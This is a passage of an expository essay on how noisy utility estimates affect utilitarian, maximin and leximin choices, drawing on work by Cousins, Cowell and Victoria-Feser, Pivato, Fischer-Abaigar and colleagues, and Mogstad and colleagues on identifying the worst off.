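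Unlike the column for the average, the two columns for the minimum also depend on the shape of the noise distribution. If the errors were uniformly distributed with the same standard deviation, none could exceed $1.73s$, so the bias couldn't either, however large the group. Noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution would make the bias worse. An agent may have a fair idea of its typical error but know little about the rare large errors that determine the minimum of a large group.

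In the running example with $s = 2$, the estimated minimum averages 0.99 for A, 3.48 for B and 3.62 for C, compared with true values of 1, 5 and 5. Noise therefore shrinks B's apparent lead over A from 4 to about 2.5. It also separates B from C, although their true minima are equal, because B has two people at 5 and C has only one. Under a rule that nobody may fall below 4, the average estimated minima of B and C both fail, although their true minima pass.

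### The worst case is the same for both

If no single estimate is off by more than $d$, the estimated average is off by at most $d$, since an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them. The estimated minimum is also off by at most $d$. Every estimate is at least the lowest true utility minus $d$, so the estimated minimum is too. The estimated minimum is also at most the lowest true utility plus $d$, because it cannot exceed the estimate for the person who is truly worst off.

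In mathematical terms, both aggregates have a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that neither can move by more than the largest error in any single utility. Both move by that much when every error has the same size and direction. Some rules between them have no such limit. The geometric mean of three people at 9 and one at 0 is 0, but it jumps to 2.9 if the agent estimates the last person's utility at 0.1. Cousins lists the geometric mean among the welfare functions that are statistically unstable to estimate.

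So an adversary who chose the errors, subject only to a cap on their size, would do no more damage to the minimum than to the average. The two aggregates respond differently when some errors are smaller than the cap or when errors point in different directions. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in an average but not in a minimum, though errors about people who are clearly well off have no effect on the minimum.

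An example from Cousins shows how much the second point can matter. One group's utility is 4, give or take 1, and another's is 9, give or take 8. The largest possible error is 8, so the Lipschitz constant guarantees only that the estimated minimum is within 8 of the truth. But the first group has between 3 and 5 and the second between 1 and 17, so the lower of the two is between 1 and 5, or $3 \pm 2$. The same information puts the average between 2 and 11. The agent knows the minimum much more precisely than the average because most of its uncertainty is about the better-off group.

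Whether a planner is estimating the minimum or the average affects whose utility is worth measuring. Cousins imagines two groups whose expected utilities are 1 and 10. To estimate the minimum, the planner should put nearly all its effort into the first group. Once the planner knows the second group's utility to within 9, measuring it more precisely is useless. For the average, errors in the two groups' utilities matter equally. Cousins concludes that drawing equal samples from every group, or samples in proportion to group size, may look fair but is a poor way to serve the worst off.

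### Which rule makes more mistakes?

The true totals of A and B are 27 and 23. Comparing their estimates involves eight independent errors, whose combined standard deviation is $2\sqrt{8} \approx 5.7$ when $s = 2$. The sum therefore ranks the two options wrongly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4}{2\sqrt{8}}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

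Maximin should rank B above A, but numerical integration shows that B's lowest estimate falls below A's about 16% of the time. Maximin errs less often than the sum here because Ana has so much at stake. She loses 4 under A and the other three gain 8 between them, so the true sums differ by 4, and the noise in all eight estimates can obscure that difference. The true minimums also differ by 4, but most of the noise is in the estimates for people who are not at the bottom.

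If only Ana's estimates mattered, maximin would be wrong just 8% of the time. The other errors occur because Ben, Chloe and Dev are all within 2 units of the lowest utility under B, so any of them may appear worse off than Ana is under A.

In this example, maximin leads to the wrong choice less often than utilitarianism does, but its mistakes are more serious when each rule is judged by its own standard. Wrongly choosing A lowers the minimum by 4, while wrongly choosing B lowers the average by 1.

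Now take a thousand people and two new options. Everybody has 5 under one and 5.5 under the other, so both rules should prefer the second. The difference between the two estimated averages has a standard deviation of 0.09. The true difference of 0.5 is more than five times that, so comparing averages favors the wrong option only about once in 90 million tries. Maximin chooses the wrong option about 30% of the time. Both estimated minima are too low by about 6.5 on average, which doesn't change which option looks better because it lowers both equally. But each minimum also varies with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is larger than the true difference. Adding people would help very little, since maximin would still be wrong about 22% of the time with a million.

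The bias does more damage when many people are at or near the lowest utility under one option and few are under the other. Suppose that under the first option one person has 1 and the other 999 have 9, while under the second everybody has 5. This is roughly the choice between A and B in a bigger population. The estimate for the person at 1 is 1 on average, but the lowest of the thousand estimates around 5 is about $-1.5$ on average. A maximin agent therefore picks the first option nearly nine times in ten, leaving somebody at 1 who could have had 5. It does this to protect whoever looks worst off under the second option, since at least one of a thousand noisy estimates is nearly always very low.

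So maximin usually protects Ana when there are four people but usually fails to when there are a thousand, even though the noise in each estimate is the same.

We can put this more generally. Let $D$ be the difference between two options' totals and $m$ the difference between their minima. The sum makes a mistake with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|D|}{s\sqrt{2n}}\right).$$

If a single person is far below everyone else under each option, maximin makes a mistake with probability

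$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

So without crowding, maximin is the more reliable rule whenever $|m|$ is larger than $|D|/\sqrt{n}$, as in the choice between A and B, where $m$ is 4 and $D/\sqrt{n}$ is 2. Crowding makes maximin less reliable, and the table shows roughly when this matters. The lowest estimate among ten people with the same utility will be about $1.5s$ below their true level, and among a thousand about $3.2s$. People further above the worst-off person than that will rarely affect the estimated minimum.

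The sum is also unreliable in large groups when an option changes things for very few people. Suppose that $s = 1$ and that 999 people have 9 under both options, while one person has 1 under the first option and 5 under the second. Both rules should prefer the second option. But a gain of 4 is small compared with the noise in two totals of a thousand estimates each, so the sum chooses wrongly 46% of the time, while maximin does so well under 1% of the time.

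If the agent knows that the 999 are unaffected, it can estimate their utilities once and use the same numbers for both options. The errors in those estimates then cancel exactly, just as a constant offset does, and the sum becomes as reliable as maximin. The calculations above assume that a person's errors under different options are independent. Real errors about the same person will often be partly alike, which helps the sum more than it helps maximin, because maximin often compares one person's estimate under one option with another person's under the other.

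An agent using maximin can also reduce the effect of noise by comparing groups of people. Cousins's examples and Rawls's principle are both about groups. If the agent divides the thousand people into ten groups of a hundred and applies maximin to the group averages, each average has an error of only 0.2. The agent will then prefer 5.5 to 5 more than 99 times in 100. But if one person in a group is at 1 and the other 99 members are all at 9, the group's average is 8.92, so an agent applying maximin to groups would pick the option that leaves that person at 1. Averaging therefore hides people who really are badly off, unless the groups happen to separate them from the rest.

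### One wildly wrong estimate

The errors so far have been at most a few times $s$, but a misplaced decimal point can produce a much larger one. If the agent records Ana's utility under B as 50 instead of 5, B's total becomes 68, and a utilitarian picks B whatever the other eleven estimates are. Maximin is unaffected, since Ben still has 5.

Economists who work with income surveys know this problem well. Cowell and Victoria-Feser (2000), in *Distributional Analysis*, study it with a tool from statistics called the influence function. They replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data with a false value $z$, and ask how quickly a statistic changes as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero. For an average $\mu$, the contaminated value is

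$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon z = \mu + \varepsilon(z - \mu),$$

so the influence is $z - \mu$. This has no upper limit: the further the false value is from the average, the more it matters. In the choice between 5 for everyone and 5.5 for everyone, an agent that records one person's 5 as 506 will choose the worse option, even if the other 1,999 estimates are perfect.

A false value's influence on the median or any other quantile, by contrast, depends on which side of the quantile it falls, not on how far away it is. Cowell and Victoria-Feser find that this influence stays bounded as long as there are people near the quantile and that, under mild conditions, it remains bounded as the quantile approaches the bottom of the distribution. As in the example, a false value high up has little effect on a statistic that depends only on the bottom.

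Cowell and Victoria-Feser are mainly concerned with rankings of whole distributions. Economists often look for cases in which one income distribution is better than another according to every welfare function that adds up an increasing, concave function of incomes. Such a ranking would decide the choice for both utilitarians and prioritarians. Cowell and Victoria-Feser prove that a vanishingly small amount of contamination can destroy this agreement. If the false value in the worse distribution is large enough, that distribution will have the higher average, and the welfare functions will no longer all agree, even though all the other incomes are unchanged.

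Cowell and Victoria-Feser (1996) showed in *Robustness Properties of Inequality Measures* that contaminated data can severely distort measures of inequality. Their *Poverty measurement with contaminated data*, published the same year, reported that an important and commonly used class of poverty measures is robust. Poverty measures usually concern people below some line, so a fortune recorded by mistake at the top of the distribution hardly affects them.

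A single estimate that is far too low can reverse maximin's ranking without changing the utilitarian one. If the agent records Dev's 7 under B as 0.7, B's minimum drops from 5 to 0.7 and maximin ranks B below A. B's sum falls by only 6.3, and it was already lower than A's. One such error can pull the minimum down to the bottom of the scale in a group of any size. If the agent instead overstates the worst-off person's utility, the minimum rises only as far as the next-lowest estimate. Under A, that estimate is 8, so the error could still lift A's minimum above B's 5.

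Restricting the scale solves most of the problem for the sum. If every estimate must lie between 0 and 10, one mistake can change the average across a thousand people by at most 0.01, though it can still change the minimum by as much as 10.

The usual statistical remedy is to discard extreme values before averaging. Cowell and Victoria-Feser propose comparisons based on these trimmed means, but they stress that an extreme value may be real. In one of their examples, everybody in a population buys a lottery ticket and the richest person wins. The winner's income then changes the welfare ranking in much the same way as a recording error would. They argue that whether to count it is partly a matter of economic and ethical judgment.

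This judgment is harder when the rule favours the worse off. A utilitarian who trims the highest estimates loses some accuracy about the best off, but an agent that trims the lowest ones to protect maximin from errors will remove the people maximin is meant to protect. Under option A, the utilities are 1, 8, 9 and 9, and a mechanical test for outliers would pick out Ana, whose utility is 1.

### Utilitarianism in large populations

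The sum is very reliable in a large group. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) concludes that utilitarianism is "actually fairly easy to achieve", given a large enough population with certain statistical regularities. He sees this as an answer to the standard complaint that utilitarianism is impossible in practice.

In his model, the planner observes each person's utility with a random error and also doesn't know how to compare people's scales. The truly comparable utility is $c_i u_i(x)$, where $c_i$ is an unknown conversion factor. The planner ignores the conversion factors, averages the noisy observations, and picks the option with the highest average. Pivato makes three assumptions:

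- The conversion factors are independent between people, average 1, and have a variance of at most $\sigma_c^2$.
- For each option, the errors are independent between people, average zero, and have a variance of at most $\sigma_e^2$. One person's errors under different options may be related.
- For each option, the average squared utility is below some number $M^2$.

The conversion factors must also be independent of the errors. The planner then comes within $\delta$ of the highest possible average utility, with probability at least $1-p$, if the population has at least

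$$\frac{8\,(M^2\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2)}{p\,\delta^2}$$

members. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between $-9$ and 9, $M$ is 5, $\sigma_c^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 5. To come within 0.2 of the optimum with 99% probability, the planner needs 600,000 people.

The proof starts from the variance of the difference between estimated and true average utility, which is at most $(M^2\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n$ by the same arithmetic that gave $s^2/n$ above. The planner can lose more than $\delta$ only if the estimate for the best option or the chosen one is off by more than $\delta/2$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean, bounds the probability of an error that large. Because the inequality holds for noise of any shape, the number of people it requires is very conservative. In a choice between two options, fewer than 20,000 people would be enough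 in this example if the averages are close to normally distributed.

In another respect, the number is too optimistic. The proof takes a limit that holds for an option fixed in advance and applies it to the chosen option, which the planner picks partly because its errors happen to be favourable. The formula is safe for two options, but with $k$ options the same argument needs $4k$ in place of the 8, so three options would require 900,000 people.

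Pivato also shows that the planner may be able to use people's rankings of the options instead of numerical utilities. Under the Borda rule with three options, each person's favourite gets 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. Replacing utilities with points adds another error for each person, but in his model these errors also average out, and with three options the Borda winner approaches the utilitarian optimum as the population grows. The model assumes that each person's utilities come from the same symmetric distribution, and that people who rank the options one way don't feel more strongly than people who rank them another way.

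The second condition is demanding. If tied options share their points, A scores 6 in our example and B and C score 3 each, so the Borda rule agrees with the sum. If Ana's utility under B and C rises from 5 to 10, both totals become 28, just above A's 27. But nobody's ranking changes, so A still wins under the Borda rule by 6 points to 3. The errors don't average out when, as here, a minority has a great deal to lose. Pivato proves nothing comparable for maximin, which could hardly benefit from such averaging.

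### Errors that people share

Pivato's planner relies on each person's error being independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that any two people's errors for the same option have correlation $r$. The variance of the average then includes $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right) = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

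The second part shrinks toward zero as the group grows, but the first doesn't depend on $n$, so the standard deviation never falls below $s\sqrt{r}$. With a correlation of 0.1, estimates from a thousand people, or even a million, are about as informative as ten independent ones.

In the choice between 5 and 5.5 for each of a thousand people, this correlation raises the sum's error rate from about one in 90 million to 29%, if the shared errors for the two options are independent of each other. Maximin's error rate rises only from 30% to about 35%. Nearly all the sum's advantage in this example came from assuming that different people's errors were independent.

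A shared error moves the minimum and the average by the same amount, so it does not favour either rule. For a given total amount of noise, a shared error leaves less variation between people, which multiplies the minimum's downward bias by $\sqrt{1-r}$. If $r$ is 1, everybody's estimate, the minimum and the average are all off by the same amount.

Shared errors do harm when they are specific to an option, like a false belief about what B involves. In introducing his model, Pivato notes that voters may have incorrect beliefs about the long-term consequences of policies, and that people's beliefs about their own happiness are "subject to systematic biases". Yet the model treats all such mistakes as independent noise that averages to zero. That is plausible if each voter misreads a policy in their own way, but much less so if they all heard the same misleading account of it.

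Some correlation between errors is harmless. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows this for a related problem, in which a large society votes to find the correct answer to a question. A suitable voting rule still converges on that answer as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. If each person's errors resemble those of twenty friends and nobody else's, about 2% of all pairs are correlated in a town of a thousand and almost none in a city of a million, so the average covariance shrinks towards zero. If everybody relies on the same newspaper, the average covariance does not shrink.

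An agent that estimates everyone's utility itself is closer to the second case. Pivato's voters report on their own lives, and each has a separate source of information. The agent's estimates for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev under option B all depend on the same understanding of what B would do, and adding estimates for another thousand people would not correct a mistake in that understanding.

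## How often can the worst-off person be identified correctly?

An agent using maximin judges each option by the person who appears worst off. Under option A, Ana has a utility of 1 and the other three people have at least 8. If every estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, Ana's estimate is the lowest about 99% of the time. Under option C, she has 5 and the others have 6, and her estimate is the lowest only about 39% of the time. Each of the others has the lowest estimate about 20% of the time, so Ana is still the person most likely to be identified as worst off, but the agent will usually identify somebody else.

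In a large population, many people are usually close to the bottom, so it is nearly impossible to identify the single worst-off person. Researchers therefore tend to ask what share of a worst-off group an institution can identify, or which people could be the worst off.

### A model of screening

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider a planner who wants to find the share $\beta$ of a population with the lowest welfare, such as the worst-off fifth ($\beta = 0.2$). The planner cannot see anyone's welfare $Y$, but has a prediction $\hat Y$ for each person and can screen, or look more closely at, a share $\alpha$ of the population. Under the model's assumptions, the best policy is to screen the share $\alpha$ with the lowest predictions. Its value $V$ is the fraction of the truly worst-off whom the planner screens.

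The model assumes that welfare $Y$ is normally distributed and that the prediction errors $Y - \hat Y$ are also normal, equally variable for everyone and independent of the prediction $\hat Y$. (In the last section, the noise was independent of the true utility instead. Here the predictions vary less than true welfare, as in a well-fitted regression.) Then $Y$ and $\hat Y$ are jointly normal, and $R^2$, the share of the variance in welfare that the predictions explain, is enough to describe how good they are. The correlation between $Y$ and $\hat Y$ is $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$.

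Now rescale both variables to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $z_\alpha$ be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\alpha$. The planner screens a person if $\hat Y$ is below $z_\alpha$, and the person is among the worst-off if $Y$ is below $z_\beta$. Writing $\Phi_2$ for the probability that both happen, we get

$$V(\alpha, \beta, R^2) = \frac{\Phi_2(z_\alpha, z_\beta; \rho)}{\beta}.$$

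Suppose $R^2 = 0.25$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$. Then $\rho = 0.5$, both cutoffs are $-0.84$, $\Phi_2$ is about 0.087 and $V$ is about 0.44. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are in the worst-off fifth. The planner screens 200 people and finds about 87 of the worst-off. Picking 200 people at random would find about 40.

Under the same assumptions, the 113 people the planner misses are on average 1.31 standard deviations below the population mean. The cutoff is 0.84 below, so most of them are not borderline cases. The people the planner finds are on average 1.51 below. The 113 people selected in place of those missed are close to average, at only 0.07 below the mean.

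The chance of being screened does rise as welfare falls. For a person with standardized welfare $y$ it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\alpha - \rho y}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

which is 31% for someone exactly at the cutoff, 57% at two standard deviations below the mean, and 78% at three. Only about one person in 740 is that badly off, and the planner still misses such a person 22% of the time. This matters for maximin because $V$ counts every miss equally, whether the person is just below the cutoff or at the very bottom. A planner could therefore have a high $V$ and still overlook the one person maximin is about.

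### Better predictions or wider screening?

The planner can find more of the worst-off by predicting better or by screening more people. In the example, raising the share screened from 20% to 40% raises $V$ from 0.44 to 0.69. Raising $R^2$ by the same 0.2, from 0.25 to 0.45, raises $V$ only to 0.54. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of the first gain to the second the prediction-access ratio. Here it is about 2.4, so screening more people is the better investment if it costs less than 2.4 times as much as improving prediction.

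For small changes, we can read the two gains off the derivatives of $V$:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\beta - \rho z_\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial R^2} = \frac{\varphi_2(z_\alpha, z_\beta; \rho)}{2\beta\rho},$$

where $\varphi_2$ is the joint density of the two standardized variables. The $\Phi$ term in the derivative for screening is the chance that the next person in the queue really is among the worst-off. In the example it is 31%, and dividing by $\beta$ gives 1.6, so each further percentage point of the population screened adds about 1.6 points to $V$. A further percentage point of $R^2$ adds about 0.6.

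Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it can help most when predictions are either very poor or nearly perfect. The derivative for prediction has $\rho$ in the denominator, so it grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches zero. A planner who has been choosing at random therefore gains a lot from even a slightly informative prediction. The derivative also grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1, provided that $\alpha = \beta$, because the only people still misclassified are right next to the cutoff and a tiny improvement sorts many of them correctly. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, nearly perfect predictions already fill every screening slot with someone from the worst-off group. If $\alpha$ is larger, they already reach nearly all of that group. In both cases, there is little left to gain.

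Between those extremes, screening more people usually helps more than improving predictions. A small increase in $\alpha$ is provably worth at least as much as an equal increase in $R^2$ whenever $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85, $\beta$ is between 3% and 50%, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$. The advantage is very large when the planner can screen only a tiny share of the population. Nearly everyone ranked highest for screening is then badly off even without better predictions, so the number of people screened limits $V$.

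The theorem compares raising $R^2$ by one percentage point with screening one more percentage point of the population. These may differ in cost, so a planner has to account for their costs before acting on the result. The researchers also plot a case in which screening costs four times as much as prediction. Improving prediction is then the better investment in more situations, but expanding screening is still better when capacity is small.

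The model also assumes that screening reveals who is really badly off, and that screening someone who turns out to be fine does no harm. These assumptions fit a job centre that can interview people. An agent choosing between A, B and C can do something similar by asking further questions about everyone who might be worst off. If it can't learn more, a longer list of candidates doesn't help it.

### Long-term unemployment in Germany

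Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tried the approach on a 2% sample of German labour market records. They took from it 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015 and involved 274,515 jobseekers. They wanted to predict, on the day somebody registers as a jobseeker, how many days that person will stay unemployed, up to 24 months. The predictors covered demographic traits, employment history and the most recent job.

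They trained the model, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on spells from 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells from 2015. They needed the gap between training and test years because an employment office in early 2015 could only have trained a model on spells whose outcomes it already knew. The model reached an $R^2$ of 0.15 on the test data, which they describe as typical for predictions of this kind.

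Under German law, people count as long-term unemployed after a year, which applied to about 15% of the cases. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. Finding three quarters of them would require screening about 40% of all jobseekers. When the worst-off group was defined in other ways, finding three quarters of it still required screening a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the group's own share.

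The normal model is somewhat pessimistic here. With $R^2 = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the formula gives 23% and 47%, while the observed values are 28% and 56%. This isn't surprising, since spells of unemployment are far from normally distributed. Most are short and a few are very long. But the comparison between expanding screening capacity and improving prediction came out much as the theory predicts. With the trained model, adding 10 percentage points of capacity helped more than adding 0.1 to $R^2$ over a wide range of capacities. When the researchers replaced the predictions with a constant, making the choice of whom to screen random, better prediction helped more once the office could screen at least 10% of jobseekers.

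A decision tree only four levels deep, small enough to print on one page, found between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off than the full model. An office could make up for this by screening a few more people, and its caseworkers could see why the tree selected someone.

Length of unemployment is an imperfect measure of welfare. Someone with savings and a working partner may be better off after 14 months without a job than a single parent is after two. The figures above measure how well the model finds long spells, and an agent that inferred welfare from the length of a spell would make further mistakes.

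### Which households are poor?

Governments that want to help poor households often don't know which households are poor, because measuring what a household consumes takes a long interview. Many instead use a proxy means test, in which officials score each household on a few easily observed characteristics, such as its size and the gender of its head (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017). In a common version, researchers use survey data to regress the logarithm of consumption on these characteristics, then use the result to score households outside the survey.

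Such a test can fail in two ways. An exclusion error leaves out a poor household, and an inclusion error lets in one that isn't poor. In the notation of the screening model, the share of poor households left out is $1 - V$. The share of selected households that aren't poor is

$$1 - \frac{\beta V}{\alpha}.$$

If the programme selects exactly as many households as are poor, the two shares are equal, because every poor household left out is replaced by one that isn't poor. In the example with $R^2 = 0.25$, both are 56%.

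*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed several versions of the test with data from nine African countries. The standard version helped filter out households that weren't poor, but it also excluded many poor ones, which reduced the programme's effect on poverty.

The normal model suggests one reason for this lopsided pattern. A regression's predictions vary less than the true values, so fewer households have a predicted consumption below the poverty line than really live below it. Suppose 20% of households are poor and the predictions explain half of the variance in log consumption. Then only about 12% of households have a predicted consumption below the line. About a third of those selected aren't poor, and the test leaves out 61% of the poor. If the test instead selected the 20% of households with the lowest predicted consumption, 43% of those selected wouldn't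 be poor and 43% of the poor would be left out.

Methods that focus on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better in Brown and colleagues' comparison. An ordinary regression predicts the average consumption of households with given characteristics, whereas a quantile regression can predict, say, the level that only a fifth of them fall below. If consumption varies equally around the average for every type of household, this lowers all the predictions by the same amount, so the test selects more households but ranks them in the same order. If consumption varies more for some types, their predictions fall further and the ranking changes, giving higher priority to households that might be very poor, even if they are no poorer on average.

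An agent that cares mainly about the worst off has reason to tolerate inclusion errors in order to avoid exclusion errors, but inclusion errors still waste time or money. An unnecessary interview takes an hour or so, whereas a cash transfer to a household that isn't poor uses up money that a poor one could have had.

### Who could be in last place?

Even good estimates of everyone's position may not show who is worst off. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) developed a way to state how much a set of estimates reveals about ranks by comparing them in pairs.

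To find the possible ranks of one place among $p$, we estimate its difference from each of the others and put a confidence interval around every difference. The intervals must be wide enough that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true differences. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, find the right width by simulation. They draw many sets of random errors with the estimated variances and covariances, record the largest standardized difference in each set, and set the width using the value that only 5% of these exceed. If $a$ places are clearly higher and $b$ are clearly lower, the rank, counting from the top, is between $a + 1$ and $p - b$.

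One example ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poorer families do later in life. Albany has the lowest estimate, 0.331, with a standard error of 0.002. Jordan is next with 0.413, but its standard error is 0.050. The 95% confidence set for Albany's rank is 4 to 5 and the one for Jordan's is 2 to 5, so either could be last. Albany's rank is uncertain only because Jordan's estimate is imprecise.

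Mogstad and colleagues applied the method to estimates by Raj Chetty and coauthors, based on US tax records, of the average national income rank that people whose parents were at the 25th percentile reached in their thirties. Among the 50 most populous commuting zones (areas within which people live and work), the estimates run from 0.457 in San Francisco to 0.355 in Charlotte. Mogstad and colleagues narrowed last place to three zones with 95% confidence.

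These figures partly reflect which kinds of families live in each zone, so Chetty and a coauthor also estimated the effect of the place itself by studying children whose families moved. Those estimates are much noisier, and based on them, any of 48 of the 50 zones could be last.

Smaller areas are harder to rank. Seattle and the surrounding county have 397 census tracts, each with a few thousand residents. Even the tract with the highest estimate could be in the bottom third, and the one with the seventh-highest estimate could be among the lowest four.

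Such estimates still have some value. The confidence sets are cautious, because a place stays in the set unless the data clearly rule it out, and the guarantee has to hold whatever the true values are. When Mogstad and colleagues lowered the confidence level for the movers' estimates from 95% to 5%, 23 zones could still be last, although 23 zones drawn at random would include the true last place 46% of the time. The sets show what we can be sure of, but an agent that has to act may do much better than chance at picking the last place even when it can't be sure of its choice.

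Chetty and his coauthors have defended the tract estimates along similar lines, arguing that most of the variation between tracts is real because the estimated noise is small compared with the total variation. Mogstad and colleagues answer that this concerns the average tract and implies nothing about the precision of any particular one. Both points seem right to me, and which one matters depends on the decision.

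 A programme that spreads its money over a hundred low-scoring tracts can rely on the average, whereas maximin depends on one particular place.

### The wrong person or the wrong minimum

An agent can be wrong about who is worst off and still be nearly right about how badly off that person is. Under option B, Ana and Ben both have 5, so mistaking one for the other doesn't affect the minimum. Under option A, by contrast, the agent almost always correctly identifies Ana as the worst off, but its estimate of her utility is typically off by about 2.

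The American data contain a similar case at the top of the ranking. With 95% confidence, San Francisco is first or second among the 50 largest zones. Mogstad and colleagues also used a method by Isaiah Andrews and coauthors to calculate a confidence interval for the true mobility of the zone with the highest estimate. Yet that interval runs from 0.39 to 0.46, which covers more than half of the range between the lowest and highest of the 50 estimates.

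How much does it matter if the agent helps the wrong person? Suppose that two people's utilities differ by $g$ and the agent helps whoever has the lower estimate. It picks the wrong one with probability $\Phi(-g/(s\sqrt{2}))$, and then the person it helps is $g$ units better off than the one it should have helped. With $s = 2$:

| Gap between the two people | Chance of picking the wrong one | Chance times gap |
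|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.05 |

As the gap grows, mistakes matter more but become rarer. The product of the gap and the probability of a mistake, shown in the last column, never exceeds about $0.24s$, which it reaches when the gap is slightly larger than $s$.

This reassuring result depends on there being only two candidates. If one person has a utility of 1 and 999 others have 9, the lowest of the 999 estimates averages only about 2.5, as the last section explains. The agent then picks the wrong person roughly a quarter of the time and helps someone who is 8 units better off than the worst-off person.

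A near-tie can also lead to a harmful choice if the agent first identifies the worst-off person and then chooses the best option for that person. Suppose that option C is the status quo. Ana has 5 and the others have 6, and the agent picks the wrong person 61% of the time. Ben, Chloe and Dev all do best under A, so an agent that picks any of them will choose A, leaving Ana with 1. Confusing Ana with someone only one unit better off therefore lowers her utility by four units. An agent that instead compares the lowest estimate under each option chooses A at most 16% of the time, because A's lowest estimate would have to exceed B's. People who are almost equally badly off under one option may have opposite interests in the others, and an agent that considers only one person ignores this.

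### Defining the worst-off as a group

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treats the least advantaged as a broad class, not as the single worst-off person, and suggests two ways to define it. We could pick a social position, such as that of unskilled workers, and count everybody with the average income and wealth of that group or less. Or we could count everybody with less than half the median income and wealth. He admits that any such definition is somewhat arbitrary, and thinks we may at some point appeal to what is practical.

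Averaging over a group greatly reduces independent noise, so classes are easier to rank than individuals. In the tax-record estimates for the 50 largest commuting zones, only zones ranked 31st or lower could belong to the bottom third, and only zones ranked 20th or higher could belong to the top third. Someone who wanted to treat the top and bottom thirds differently could therefore be confident of not confusing them.

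The gain is greatest when the agent can tell who belongs to the class without estimating anyone's welfare, as with an occupation. If it has to use predicted welfare, it will misclassify many people. In the screening example, the true worst-off fifth is on average 1.40 standard deviations below the population mean, but the fifth with the lowest predictions is only 0.70 below. In that model, the selected class is always $\rho$ times as far below the mean as a perfectly selected class of the same size. Much of the appeal of a policy that is good for the selected class may then come from its effects on people who are not badly off.

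The usual objection is that a class average doesn't show who is worst off within the class. If Ana, Ben and Chloe form one class and Dev another, the first class averages 6 under A, 5.33 under B and 5.67 under C, and Dev is above that average under every option. Maximin over classes therefore chooses A, even if the agent knows every utility exactly. Within a class, the rule adds up utilities, so Ana's loss of 4 gets no extra weight against Ben's and Chloe's gains. The larger the class, the closer maximin comes to the utilitarian rule.

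Mogstad and colleagues face the same choice with their map. They note that combining commuting zones into states or larger regions would probably give a clearer ranking but would answer a different question. A state's rank is of little use to a family looking for a good neighbourhood or an official looking for one that needs help.

Data on groups can miss badly off people, even when the groups are as small as households. Poverty programmes usually measure household consumption, which Brown and colleagues point out may be a poor guide to how individual members live. If a widow in a well-off household gets very little of what her relatives consume, a perfect measure of the household's consumption would still class her as well off.

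Rawls can reply that his principle is for a society's basic institutions. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* he says it isn't meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. A tax code cannot respond to each person's circumstances, and the prospects of a typical unskilled worker may be the most specific thing it can aim at. This is a reasonable defence of using broad classes to judge a tax code, but it doesn't justify their use by an agent choosing for four people it could ask individually.

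## Why can a very small error overturn a leximin choice?

Leximin ranks C above B because the second-lowest utility is 6 under C and 5 under B. It compares the second-lowest utilities only because the lowest are exactly equal. If the agent estimates Ana's utility under C at 4.999, B has the higher estimated minimum and leximin picks B.

A very small error cannot do the worst-off person much harm. If no estimate is off by more than $\delta$, each option's estimated minimum is also within $\delta$ of its true minimum, so the chosen option's true minimum is at most $2\delta$ below the best available. This bound does not apply to anyone else. Suppose one option gives four people 5, 6, 6 and 6, and another gives the same people 5, 9, 9 and 9. The second is better for three of them and worse for nobody. Yet an error of 0.001 in either 5 can make a leximin agent choose the first, which leaves three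 people 3 units worse off each.

### Noise removes the ties

When errors vary continuously, the probability that two estimated minima are exactly equal is zero. An agent that applies leximin to its estimates therefore almost never compares anything beyond the minima. It makes the same choices as a maximin agent with the same estimates, and maximin ranks B and C equally on their true utilities.

Suppose the noise is independent and so small that the agent never chooses A, and only people at 5 can have the lowest estimate under B or C. Ana's and Ben's estimates under B and Ana's estimate under C are then equally likely to be the lowest. The agent rejects the option with the lowest estimate, so it wrongly rejects C one time in three.

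This probability does not shrink with the noise. It is a third whether the standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.0001, but zero with no noise, so more data will not help unless it removes the error entirely. In general, if $k$ people share the lowest utility under one option and $m$ share the same lowest utility under the other, the agent rejects the first option with probability $k/(k+m)$. Leximin prefers the option with fewer people at the bottom, so the agent is right more often than not when $k$ and $m$ differ. Everyone else's utility does not affect this probability, so the agent is wrong half the time in the choice between 5, 6, 6, 6 and 5, 9, 9, 9, where each option has one person at the bottom.

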